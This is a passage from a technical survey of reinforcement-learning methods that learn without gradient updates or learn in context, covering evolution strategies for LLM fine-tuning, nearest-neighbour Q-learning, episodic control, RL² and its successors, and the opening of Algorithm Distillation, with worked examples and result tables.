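$$\eta\,\|g\| - \frac{\eta^2}{2N} \sum_j \kappa_j$$

Flat directions have $\kappa_j = 0$, so random movement along them does not worsen the objective. A larger network therefore needs a larger population only if its total curvature grows relative to its gradient.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning language models tests this reply at a far larger scale. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per update. They used standardised returns instead of ranks and left out mirrored pairs. To save memory, they perturbed each model in place, one layer at a time, then regenerated the noise from its seed to subtract it.

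Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to a question and scores each against the group's average. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. ES used the same hyperparameters for every model, while each RL run had its own hyperparameter search.

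Later comparisons found a much smaller gap. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same ES implementation with a different GRPO implementation on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, using two small models. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tuned both methods on a newer model, and ES was ahead on all four tasks when it ran for 300 updates. The Countdown accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

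| Source | Model | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 78.6 |

On the Llama model, the two ES results are nearly the same, but the GRPO results differ by 23 points. Much of the advantage originally reported for ES therefore probably came from weak GRPO baselines. ES is still competitive with 30 perturbations and billions of weights, which is remarkable.

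In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) investigated how this is possible. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of training, all 30 noisy copies of the parent scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. With so many parameters, all the noise vectors have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences show which copies lie further along the gradient. With their settings, the averaged update is also about 11 times shorter than a single perturbation. The drop from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller for the update.

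Smaller perturbations did produce some copies better than the parent, but made learning much slower. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies worked, but not as well as averaging.

The random movement barely harms performance on the current task, but it accumulates. Hoy and colleagues model it as a random walk, in which the squared length of the total weight change after $T$ updates is $\eta^2 d\,T/N$. With $\eta = 0.00075$, 4 billion weights ($d$), 30 perturbations ($N$) and 100 updates per task ($T$), the formula gives a length of 87. They measured 87.3, so nearly all the movement under ES was noise. The length under GRPO was 1.0.

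Researchers disagree about whether this drift makes models forget other skills. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fall by about 10% during Countdown training, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on four tasks in turn with ES lowered the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But the instruction-following score rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

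*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and reports that other skills remained largely intact with suitable settings. Both studies that found forgetting used only 200 training examples per task. A larger population should help if drift is the cause, because $N$ is in the denominator, while more training data should help if the cause is overfitting.

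Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO gave larger average gains in the accuracy of a single answer, while ES was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES ineffective and unstable at this scale because random noise is almost perpendicular to the useful direction, so it restricts the search to a small space built from known descent directions. The Countdown results are hard to reconcile with the claim that direct ES is ineffective, although the drift does occur.

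Another obstacle is that giving every weight of every copy its own noise uses graphics processors inefficiently. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a copy then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the copies share the main matrix multiplication, and training reaches up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that building the noise this way increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% for a matrix of that size.

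EGGROLL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent language model to 35% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO given the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest after 12 hours of training on 32 processors.

Kaya and Hashemi then dropped EGGROLL's mirrored pairs and compared each return with the average of the others, which takes one evaluation per direction instead of two. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems from 65.9% to 80.0% in the same running time. With equal numbers of evaluations, the new version halved the squared error of each update but barely changed accuracy, so the improvement came from running more updates in the same time. ES also has sensitive hyperparameters. In their tests on smaller models, quadrupling $\sigma$ from 0.001 cut the average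 reward by 70% to 100%.

### Policies with non-differentiable parts

PPO already handles discrete actions and black-box environments, so the stronger argument for ES is that it can train policies that themselves contain hard decisions. One example is the thermostat with a learned threshold $x$, where the return as a function of $x$ is flat on either side of a jump. Suppose the temperature is 17 degrees, $x$ is 19, and the return is 1 if the heating stays off and 0 otherwise. ES uses the average return when noise is added to $x$, which here is the probability that $x + \sigma\epsilon$ falls below 17. With $\sigma = 1$, this probability is 0.023 and its slope with respect to $x$ is −0.054, so lowering $x$ increases the smoothed objective, as it should.

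The noise has to be large enough to reach the jump. With $\sigma = 1$, about half the time all 30 perturbations leave the heating on, and their equal returns give no direction for the update. With $\sigma = 2$, the slope is more than twice as steep. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as a network grows, the ES update converges to the ordinary local gradient under mild conditions, so very small noise brings back the flat region that the blur was meant to remove.

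ES can also train models with discrete weights. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch entirely in 8-bit integers, with the clipping of numbers outside the integer range as its only activation function. With 1,048,576 perturbations per update, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with a basic optimiser. Training it also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, so the experiment is stronger evidence that ES can train such models than that it can do so efficiently.

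ES stores everything it learns in the weights, so it does not learn in context. It reduces each episode to a single return and discards the individual transitions after the update. The policy stays the same until every episode in the population has finished, so a discovery in one episode cannot affect actions before then.

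## Nearest-neighbour Q-learning

Nearest-neighbour Q-learning keeps the individual experiences that ES discards. The agent stores the states it visits, with an estimated Q-value for each action, and values a new state by averaging the Q-values of the most similar stored states, so a single reward can change its next decision. Schiff and colleagues discuss a version called kNN-TD, which Martín H., de Lope and Maravall (2009) presented in *The kNN-TD Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. "kNN" stands for k nearest neighbours and "TD" for temporal difference, the gap between a Bellman target and the current estimate.

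The algorithm had already won one of the six events at an international RL competition in 2008. According to a press release from its developers' university (Agencia SINC, *Un modelo computacional desarrollado en la FIUPM gana la competición internacional RL*, 2008), the agent faced 14 problems with no prior information about them. The problems ranged from a simulated game of cat and mouse to Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip upwards. Observations and actions were both noisy.

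### One update of kNN-TD

Each step of the algorithm has five parts, which de Almeida, Bazzan and Abdoos (2022) spell out in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*:

1. Rescale every state variable to run from −1 to 1, so that variables with large units do not dominate the distance.
2. Find the $k$ stored states closest to the current state $s$. Give each one a weight $w_i = 1/(1+d_i^2)$, where $d_i$ is its distance from $s$, and divide by the sum of the weights to get its share $p_i$.
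3. Estimate $Q(s,a) = \sum_i p_i Q_i(a)$ for every action and take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves.
4. Observe the reward and the next state, estimate the values there in the same way, and compute the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$.
5. Correct the chosen action's value at every neighbour, $Q_i(a) \leftarrow Q_i(a) + \alpha\, \delta\, p_i$, with step size $\alpha$.

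Suppose $k = 3$ and the agent can go left or right.

| Stored state | Distance | Weight | Share | Q-value, left | Q-value, right | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 8 | 4 | 4.2 |

The weighted averages are 4.2 for left and 5.2 for right, so the agent goes right. It receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state whose best estimated value is 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, and the error is $8.2 - 5.2 = 3$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update divides a correction of 1.5 among the neighbours in proportion to their weights.

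The estimate for going right rises from 5.2 to 5.82. An ordinary table with the same step size would have raised it to 6.7. Spreading the correction makes learning slower at any one point, but it changes the estimates for every other state near A, B or C, including states the agent has never visited.

Step 5 updates the stored values by gradient descent on the squared error, since the derivative of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the stored value $Q_i(a)$ is $p_i$. Like DQN, it treats the target as a constant. It needs no backpropagation because the adjustable numbers form a single layer.

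### Smoothness and linearity

Averaging over neighbours only makes sense if nearby states have similar Q-values. Schiff and colleagues describe this as assuming a linear relationship between states and Q-values, but the accurate word is smoothness. The usual formal version is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply the values can change with the distance $\rho$ between two states:

$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s',a)| \le C\, \rho(s,s')$$

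If every neighbour lies within a distance $h$ and has the correct stored value, the average is wrong by at most $Ch$, however many times the function bends. For example, $Q(s) = 1 - |s|$ rises to a peak at zero and falls again, so no straight line fits it, but averaging neighbours within 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.1.

Linearity doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The estimate is linear in the stored Q-values, but not necessarily in the state. Suppose the true function is $Q(s) = 10s$ and the agent has stored correct values only for $s$ between 0 and 0.5. At $s = 0.9$ the true value is 9, but no average of the stored values can exceed 5.

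Devavrat Shah and Qiaomin Xie, in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, prove that the condition holds whenever rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. If $M_r$ and $M_p$ limit how fast these change, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, then

$$C = M_r + \gamma V_{\max} M_p$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and both limits equal to 1, $C$ is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for a discount of 0.99. A task with a longer horizon can therefore have much steeper Q-values, even if its dynamics are equally smooth.

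### The number of samples grows with the dimension

Suppose each state variable runs from 0 to 1, and Q-values are similar enough within cells of width 0.1 that one sample per action can represent a cell. The agent then has to try every action at least once in each cell to cover the state space. Two variables give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and six give a million. The ICR-RL paper tests on MountainCar, which has two variables, CartPole, which has four, and Acrobot, which has six (although these encode only two angles and two speeds).

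Shah and Xie turn this count into a theorem for a related algorithm. Theirs stores values at fixed grid points instead of visited states, and it updates them all together once the agent has tried every action near every grid point. Let $L$ be the expected number of steps this takes. To estimate every Q-value to within $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{L}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^7}$$

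samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the rewards. The grid spacing has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so with $d$ state variables the number of grid points grows as $1/\varepsilon^d$. In a well-behaved MDP, random actions cover the grid in a time roughly proportional to that number, and the total grows as $1/\varepsilon^{d+3}$. Halving the permitted error multiplies the samples by 32 for two variables, 128 for four and 512 for six.

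Cells of width 0.1 are coarse by the theorem's standards. With $C = 10$ and a discount of 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 on values of up to 10 requires a grid point within 0.0025 of every state. Such a grid needs about 200 points for one state variable and billions for four.

In less well-behaved MDPs, $L$ can be very large. Shah and Xie describe a chain of states in which each step sends the agent back to the start with probability one half, whatever action it takes. If the agent otherwise advances by one state, it takes about a million steps on average to reach the twentieth state.

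Shah and Xie also prove that for any learning algorithm there is some smooth MDP that requires about $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$ samples, so a better algorithm can't remove the dimension from the exponent. Zhao and Lai (2023) reached this rate in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* by reusing samples that Shah and Xie's algorithm discards after each round. The lower bound also applies to neural networks and transformers, but it describes the hardest smooth problems. On an easier problem, a method can do much better if its built-in assumptions match the structure of the task.

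The traffic-light experiment is an easier problem. Each of the 16 lights observed 11 numbers, eight of which were vehicle densities and queue lengths. Cells of width 0.1 would divide those eight alone into 100 million combinations, yet each light made only 16,000 decisions. De Almeida and colleagues found that kNN-TD brought waiting times back down within about 1,600 decisions of the first change in traffic pattern. Q-learning with a fixed table reached that level only when the same pattern returned, after which the two methods performed about equally well. The lights presumably encountered only a small part of the possible states, and nearest-neighbour methods store nothing for the rest.

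Stored experience also takes up memory, and the agent has to search it at every step. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a closely related method has strong convergence guarantees, but its model grows with every transition, so it needs too much computation for large problems or online learning.

### State labels and walls

Some tasks violate the smoothness assumption however much data the agent collects. On a four-by-four board whose squares are numbered from 0 to 15 row by row, squares 3 and 4 have adjacent numbers but lie at opposite ends of different rows, while squares 3 and 7 touch. A nearest-neighbour agent that receives only the number will average the values of the wrong squares.

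The standard remedy is one-hot encoding, which represents each state by a list of zeros with a single 1 in that state's own position. This removes the false ordering, but it makes every pair of different states equally far apart. After kNN-TD's rescaling, that distance is always $\sqrt{8}$, which gives a weight of 1/9. With $k = 5$, a state already stored contributes 69% of its own estimate, and four arbitrary states the other 31%. Setting $k = 1$ removes this noise but reduces the method to an ordinary table, which can't generalise.

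Walls can cause large errors in the value estimates even when the coordinates are meaningful. Suppose a goal worth 1 lies one step from an agent on the near side of a thin wall. A point 0.02 away on the far side is 30 steps further from the goal, so with a discount of 0.9 its best value is $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04. Averaging the two values equally gives 0.52, so an agent on the far side would wrongly expect to be close to the goal. The estimates become reliable only when the stored states are so dense that all $k$ neighbours lie on the same side. In Shah and Xie's theorem, the steepest change in value determines the spacing of the whole grid, so one wall can require a fine grid throughout the building.

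*Metric State Space Reinforcement Learning for a Vision-Capable Mobile Robot* (Zhumatiy, Gomez and colleagues, 2006) measures distance between sequences of states and actions, and its method learned directly on a real robot. This distance can separate the two sides of a wall if the robot usually reaches them by different routes. But a person still has to choose the distance measure, and choosing well requires knowing which differences matter in the task.

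### Episodic control on Atari

Video games make this choice harder, because the state is an image with thousands of pixels. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) introduced MFEC, a method that applies nearest neighbours to Atari games. One version reduces each screen of 7,056 pixels to 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances. Another version computes the 64 numbers with a neural network trained on a million frames of random play.

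MFEC stores the highest return the agent has obtained after taking a given action in a given state. If the agent meets exactly the same state again, it uses the stored value. Otherwise, for each action, it averages the values of the 11 nearest stored states. MFEC does not use Bellman targets, so errors in its estimates cannot feed back into later estimates and make them diverge.

Storing the maximum works well if the same actions always have the same results, but otherwise it makes the agent overvalue risky actions. If one lever always gives a reward of 2 and another gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the table will eventually hold 2 and 10, and the agent will keep pulling the second lever even though its average reward is only 1. Doing without Bellman targets can also slow learning. Suppose one episode passes through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to a dead end, and a later episode starts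 from $s_2$ and finds a reward. Q-learning can then raise the value of $s_1$ from stored transitions, but MFEC has to wait for an episode that goes from $s_1$ all the way to the reward.

On five Atari games, Blundell and colleagues found that MFEC learned faster at first than DQN and A3C, but some of the neural-network methods later overtook it on Q*bert and River Raid. Much of its success came from memory, since about 60% of the state-action pairs in Q*bert and 50% in Ms. Pac-Man exactly matched stored ones. In three-dimensional mazes, fewer than 0.1% matched, so it had to generalise. It learned to collect apples and avoid lemons in under 3 million frames, while A3C took over 40 million steps to do as well. MFEC was also the only method to earn a positive average reward in a maze with sparse rewards, though it needed 20 to 30 million frames.

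DeepMind's follow-up, Neural Episodic Control (NEC), learns the distance. A network turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the agent averages the values of the 50 nearest lists in its memory. Gradients through this average train the network to place screens with similar values close together. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) compared the methods on 57 games. The table shows each method's median score over the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Prioritised replay is a version of DQN that reuses informative transitions more often.

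| Frames | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | MFEC | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

MFEC with a fixed random projection was far ahead of both versions of DQN for the first 10 million frames, or about 50 hours of play. Pritzel and colleagues attribute NEC's lead over MFEC to the learned distance, which matters most in games where a few pixels decide the value of an action. A fixed pixel distance mostly reflects the background. However, NEC also replaced full returns with targets that combine 100 observed rewards with a value estimate, so the learned distance may not explain the whole difference. Unlike MFEC with a random projection, NEC requires gradient training on every new game.

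### Nearest neighbours inside ICR-RL

*Improved Memories Learning* (2020) moved closer to in-context regression. Its network takes stored experiences as input and learns how similar states are, so it can compute a weighted average of those experiences instead of encoding the task in its weights. An attention layer computes the same kind of average. ICR-RL in effect replaces the fixed distance used in nearest-neighbour Q-learning with comparisons that TabPFN learned in advance from synthetic tables.

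TabPFN beat a nearest-neighbour model inside ICR-RL, but Schiff and colleagues give only learning curves on the three control tasks for this test. The test should have suited nearest neighbours fairly well, because the shaped rewards in all three tasks change smoothly with the state. However, Wissmann and colleagues found jumps in CartPole's Q-function, and these may have hurt the nearest-neighbour model because it averages across them.

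The baseline recomputed Bellman targets for a context of selected episodes, as ICR-RL does, so the test did not include kNN-TD itself, which corrects its values after every step. Schiff and colleagues don't state the number of neighbours or whether they rescaled the state variables, and scaling could matter a great deal. In MountainCar, position has a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of only 0.14. Without rescaling, two states that differ only in velocity, one at full speed backwards and the other at full speed forwards, are no further apart than two states separated by 8% of the track, although the car can only climb the hill by building up speed.

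## RL²: a recurrent network trained to learn from its own history

A nearest-neighbour agent follows a learning rule written by a person, whereas the agent in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) acquires its rule through training. The paper used an ordinary RL algorithm to meta-train the weights of a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks. It is called RL² because one RL algorithm is used to learn another. In the same month, a DeepMind team published nearly the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016).

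### Inputs and objective

A recurrent network processes one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from each step to the next. In RL² the list has 256 numbers. At every step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag $d$ that marks the end of an episode:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1})$$

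A final layer turns $h_t$ into action probabilities. In PPO, only the training algorithm uses the reward, but an RL² network needs it as an input because its weights no longer change during the task. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. The flag lets the network distinguish a reset to the starting state from the result of its last action.

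Duan and colleagues call a series of $n$ episodes in the same MDP a trial. The hidden state persists from one episode to the next within a trial, and resets when a new trial begins with a new MDP. It therefore serves as a compressed context. The outer algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the total reward of the whole trial, averaged over MDPs $M$ from the training distribution:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{trial}} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

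A bandit with two levers shows how this objective can make exploration worthwhile. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, while lever B always gives 1 in some tasks and always gives 0 in others, with equal chances in each new task. B averages 0.5, so an agent trained on single pulls would always choose A. In a trial of ten pulls (ignoring the discount), always choosing A earns 6. Trying B once and then keeping to the better lever earns 10 if B is good and $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$ if it isn't, which averages 7.7. Trying B lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.1, but knowing which lever is better raises the expected total over the other nine by 1.8.

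Agents can learn to explore without an added bonus for curiosity. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximise reward in bandits and grid worlds. The agents explored when they had memory and the tasks had repeating structure, but stopped when either was missing.

### Bandits, random MDPs and mazes in 2016

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits whose levers each pay 1 with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with three algorithms designed for bandits. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each lever based on the results so far, then pulls the lever with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to levers it has rarely pulled. The Gittins index scores each lever by its expected reward plus the value of learning more about it. It is optimal on average for an endless discounted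 bandit, though Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. The table gives the average total reward.

| Pulls | Levers | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

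RL² matched the specialised algorithms over 10 and 100 pulls. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it achieved only 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random play. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded Gittins decisions, and it then did as well as the Gittins index. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but the outer RL algorithm had not found it.

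Wang and colleagues got similar results with two levers and 100 pulls. Their network beat Thompson sampling and UCB but not the Gittins index, although they averaged only the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings. A bandit with 11 levers gave clearer evidence of deliberate exploration. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. The trained network started with the eleventh lever, which earns 20.55 on average over five pulls, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary levers one by one.

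The learned rule can also differ from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues built a task in which each first choice usually leads to a particular second state, and one of the two second states gives a reward far more often. If the agent reaches a reward by an unlikely route, it should switch its first choice next time, because the other choice leads there more reliably. The trained network switched in this way, although the policy-gradient method that trained it does not model transitions. Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations of this behaviour are possible.

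To test sequential decision-making, Duan and colleagues generated random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 10-step episodes. They compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms, including OPSRL, which extends Thompson sampling to whole MDPs, and BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

| Episodes | Random | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
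| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

Such an MDP has 50 unknown average rewards and 450 free transition probabilities, but ten episodes provide only 100 transitions. Duan and colleagues think RL² outperforms the other methods in short trials because it learns to stop exploring sooner. A careful estimate helps in longer trials, and at 100 episodes RL² also did worse than three other hand-designed methods.

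In the last test, the agent saw a maze through a simulated camera and had to find a target that stayed in the same place throughout a trial. Training used small mazes and two episodes per trial. In new small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had seen. Over three further episodes, more than it had been trained on, the paths lengthened to about 43 steps. The second path was as short as the first or shorter in 71% of cases in larger mazes, compared with 92% in small ones. Sometimes the agent found the target in one episode but searched for it again in the next. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

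### When training discourages exploration

The objective rewards exploration only if the agent uses what it finds. In the example with levers A and B, trying B first earns more than always pulling A only if the network then picks the better lever more than 62% of the time. An untrained network falls short of this because its later choices don't depend on the result of the first pull. Trying B therefore just loses 0.1, and training pushes the network towards A. Once it always pulls A, it never receives B's payoff, so it can't learn to respond to it.

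Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed that RL² falls into this trap in practice. In their bandit, one lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, RL² collected a total reward of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the guaranteed lever. When Norman and Clune lowered that lever's reward to 0, RL² explored about as well as the bandit algorithms. RL² also learned to spin in place in a maze where most of the possible rewards were negative.

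Wang and colleagues' network learned to use the informative lever in the 11-lever bandit, even though that lever also paid less than the others on average. One possible reason is that their training at first gave a large bonus for random behaviour and then phased it out, so the network kept receiving the lever's information while it learned to use it.

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) changed the objective instead. Its variant, E-RL², designates some episodes of each trial as exploration. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as inputs, but the outer algorithm counts them as zero when it computes returns. In the lever example, this removes the 0.1 penalty for trying B first.

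One test of E-RL² was Krazy World, a grid game in which the effects of coloured tiles and movement commands change from task to task. RL² typically found one goal and then stopped exploring, while E-RL² reached the best final score of the four methods. E-RL² also solved many 20-by-20 mazes, which RL² solved only sporadically. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same masking as an option for training language models to search for information.

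Norman and Clune train two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploring policy is rewarded only when the exploiting policy does better afterwards. This method scored 127.7 on their bandit task, more than Thompson sampling. They warn that this training does not discourage the exploring policy from causing harm, for example when a robot damages a kitchen while trying out a recipe. E-RL² has the same drawback, since it also ignores penalties during exploration.

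### The cost of the outer loop

Meta-training on the random MDPs took up to 10,000 updates of 250,000 steps each, or 2.5 billion steps, to produce an agent that learns a new MDP in at most 1,000 steps. It took so many in large part because TRPO, like PPO, needs new data after each update. Success also depends on the random seed. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find out which of two unfamiliar images brought a reward, and a successful agent always chose correctly from the second attempt on. Training reached the top score with only 43% of random seeds for the better of two architectures, and 26% for the other.

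*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) replaced both the outer algorithm and the recurrent network. It stores whole trajectories and reuses them for many updates, as DQN does with single transitions. A transformer processes all the steps of a trajectory in parallel, and its output feeds both a policy and a Q-value estimate. Earlier methods of this kind rarely managed a discount factor above 0.99, at which rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little. AMAGO trains with several discount factors at once and usually acts on one of at least 0.999, which extends the horizon to about 1,000 steps.

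Grigsby and colleagues tuned AMAGO on one environment of the POPGym memory benchmark and copied the settings to 38 others. AMAGO averaged 0.95 on a scale where 0 is the worst earlier result in each environment and 1 is the best. In nine environments that mainly test recall, it scored 0.999, while the best earlier recurrent agent scored 0.19. In another test, AMAGO had to remember a clue from the first step until the last, and it succeeded with trials of up to 10,000 steps, the limit set by the processor's memory. Because AMAGO reuses old data, it can also relabel failed attempts with goals it happened to reach, which helps when rewards in the outer loop are sparse.

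### Learning over long trials

Remembering one clue is easier than combining thousands of noisy observations. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) implemented RL² with a transformer and tested it on random MDPs like those of Duan and colleagues. With budgets well beyond 500 steps, its performance got worse as the trial grew longer, even though it had more experience to learn from.

The RL³ method performs part of the learning outside the network. As the agent acts, a separate program estimates the MDP's transition probabilities and rewards, then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to get Q-values. Along with the usual history, the network receives the Q-values for the current state and the number of times the agent has tried each action there. The Q-values and counts stay the same size however long the trial is, and they don't depend on the order of the transitions. The network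 can rely on the history early in a trial, when the Q-values are poor, and on the Q-values later.

On the random MDPs, RL³ performed about as well as RL² up to 500 steps and kept improving with longer budgets. On 13-by-13 grids with obstacles and dangerous tiles, it matched RL² with only 30% as many training iterations. In five-lever bandits, the Q-values and counts contain all the relevant information, and a network given only these earned a reward of 391.8 over 500 pulls, compared with 392.1 for RL² with its full history.

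The program needs a manageable number of discrete states, so this form of RL³ can't handle continuous states. On the larger grids, it also doubled the computation per trial. Merging neighbouring squares in pairs for the Q-value estimates reduced this overhead to 10% and kept at least about 90% of the performance.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learning inside the network but gives the network a larger memory. Within an episode, this memory is a small model whose weights change at every step. At the end of each episode, METTA stores one summary of it, and in later episodes it attends to these summaries instead of to every past step. In mazes where only the goal gave a reward, METTA visited 45% of the accessible area, compared with 33% and 25% for two transformer agents, and needed about half as many steps per episode. However, METTA isn't gradient-free during the task,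 because it updates the small model's weights by gradient descent. Performance in the mazes dropped sharply when Najar and colleagues turned these updates off.

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

A learned rule includes assumptions from its training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of levers whose payoff probabilities added up to 1, the networks learned to infer one lever's payoff probability from the other's. They outperformed general bandit algorithms on such pairs, but when the levers were independent, they did worse than a network trained on independent levers. RL³ is less vulnerable to a change in tasks because the Bellman equation holds in every MDP. It stayed well ahead of RL² when Bhatia and colleagues changed the density of obstacles, the number of dangerous tiles or the reliability of movement.

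These are still variants of one task. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) argue in *AMAGO-2* that learning to adapt to entirely new tasks requires far more training tasks than researchers usually have. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has 45 for training and five for testing, which they consider unrealistically few. Adding tasks creates another problem, because those with large rewards dominate the training loss. AMAGO-2 reduces this problem by predicting which of a fixed set of bins a Q-value falls into, so the loss depends much less on the rewards' scale.

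Meta-training has helped language models transfer to unseen types of household task, raising success on one type from 58% to 81% according to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). METTA also did better on Meta-World than the argument about the number of tasks would suggest. It succeeded in more than half of its attempts at task types absent from training, far ahead of RL². But Najar and colleagues ran RL² and the other baselines with default hyperparameters, which may have widened the gap. On the version with ten training tasks, METTA did about as well without gradient updates to its memory, so those updates don't explain its result there.

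## Algorithm Distillation: a transformer trained on learning histories

When Duan and colleagues tested RL² on long bandit problems, the outer RL algorithm failed to find the best strategy, but the same network learned it by imitating recorded decisions. Algorithm Distillation (AD), introduced in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), trains a transformer by imitation alone. Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded ordinary RL agents while they learned many tasks, and trained the transformer to predict the agents' next actions. The transformer could then learn new tasks with its weights frozen.

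### From recorded runs to a frozen model

The method has three stages:

1. Draw a task from a family of related tasks and train a new RL agent on it until it converges. Save every observation, action and reward along the way. Repeat this for $N$ tasks. Each record is called a learning history.
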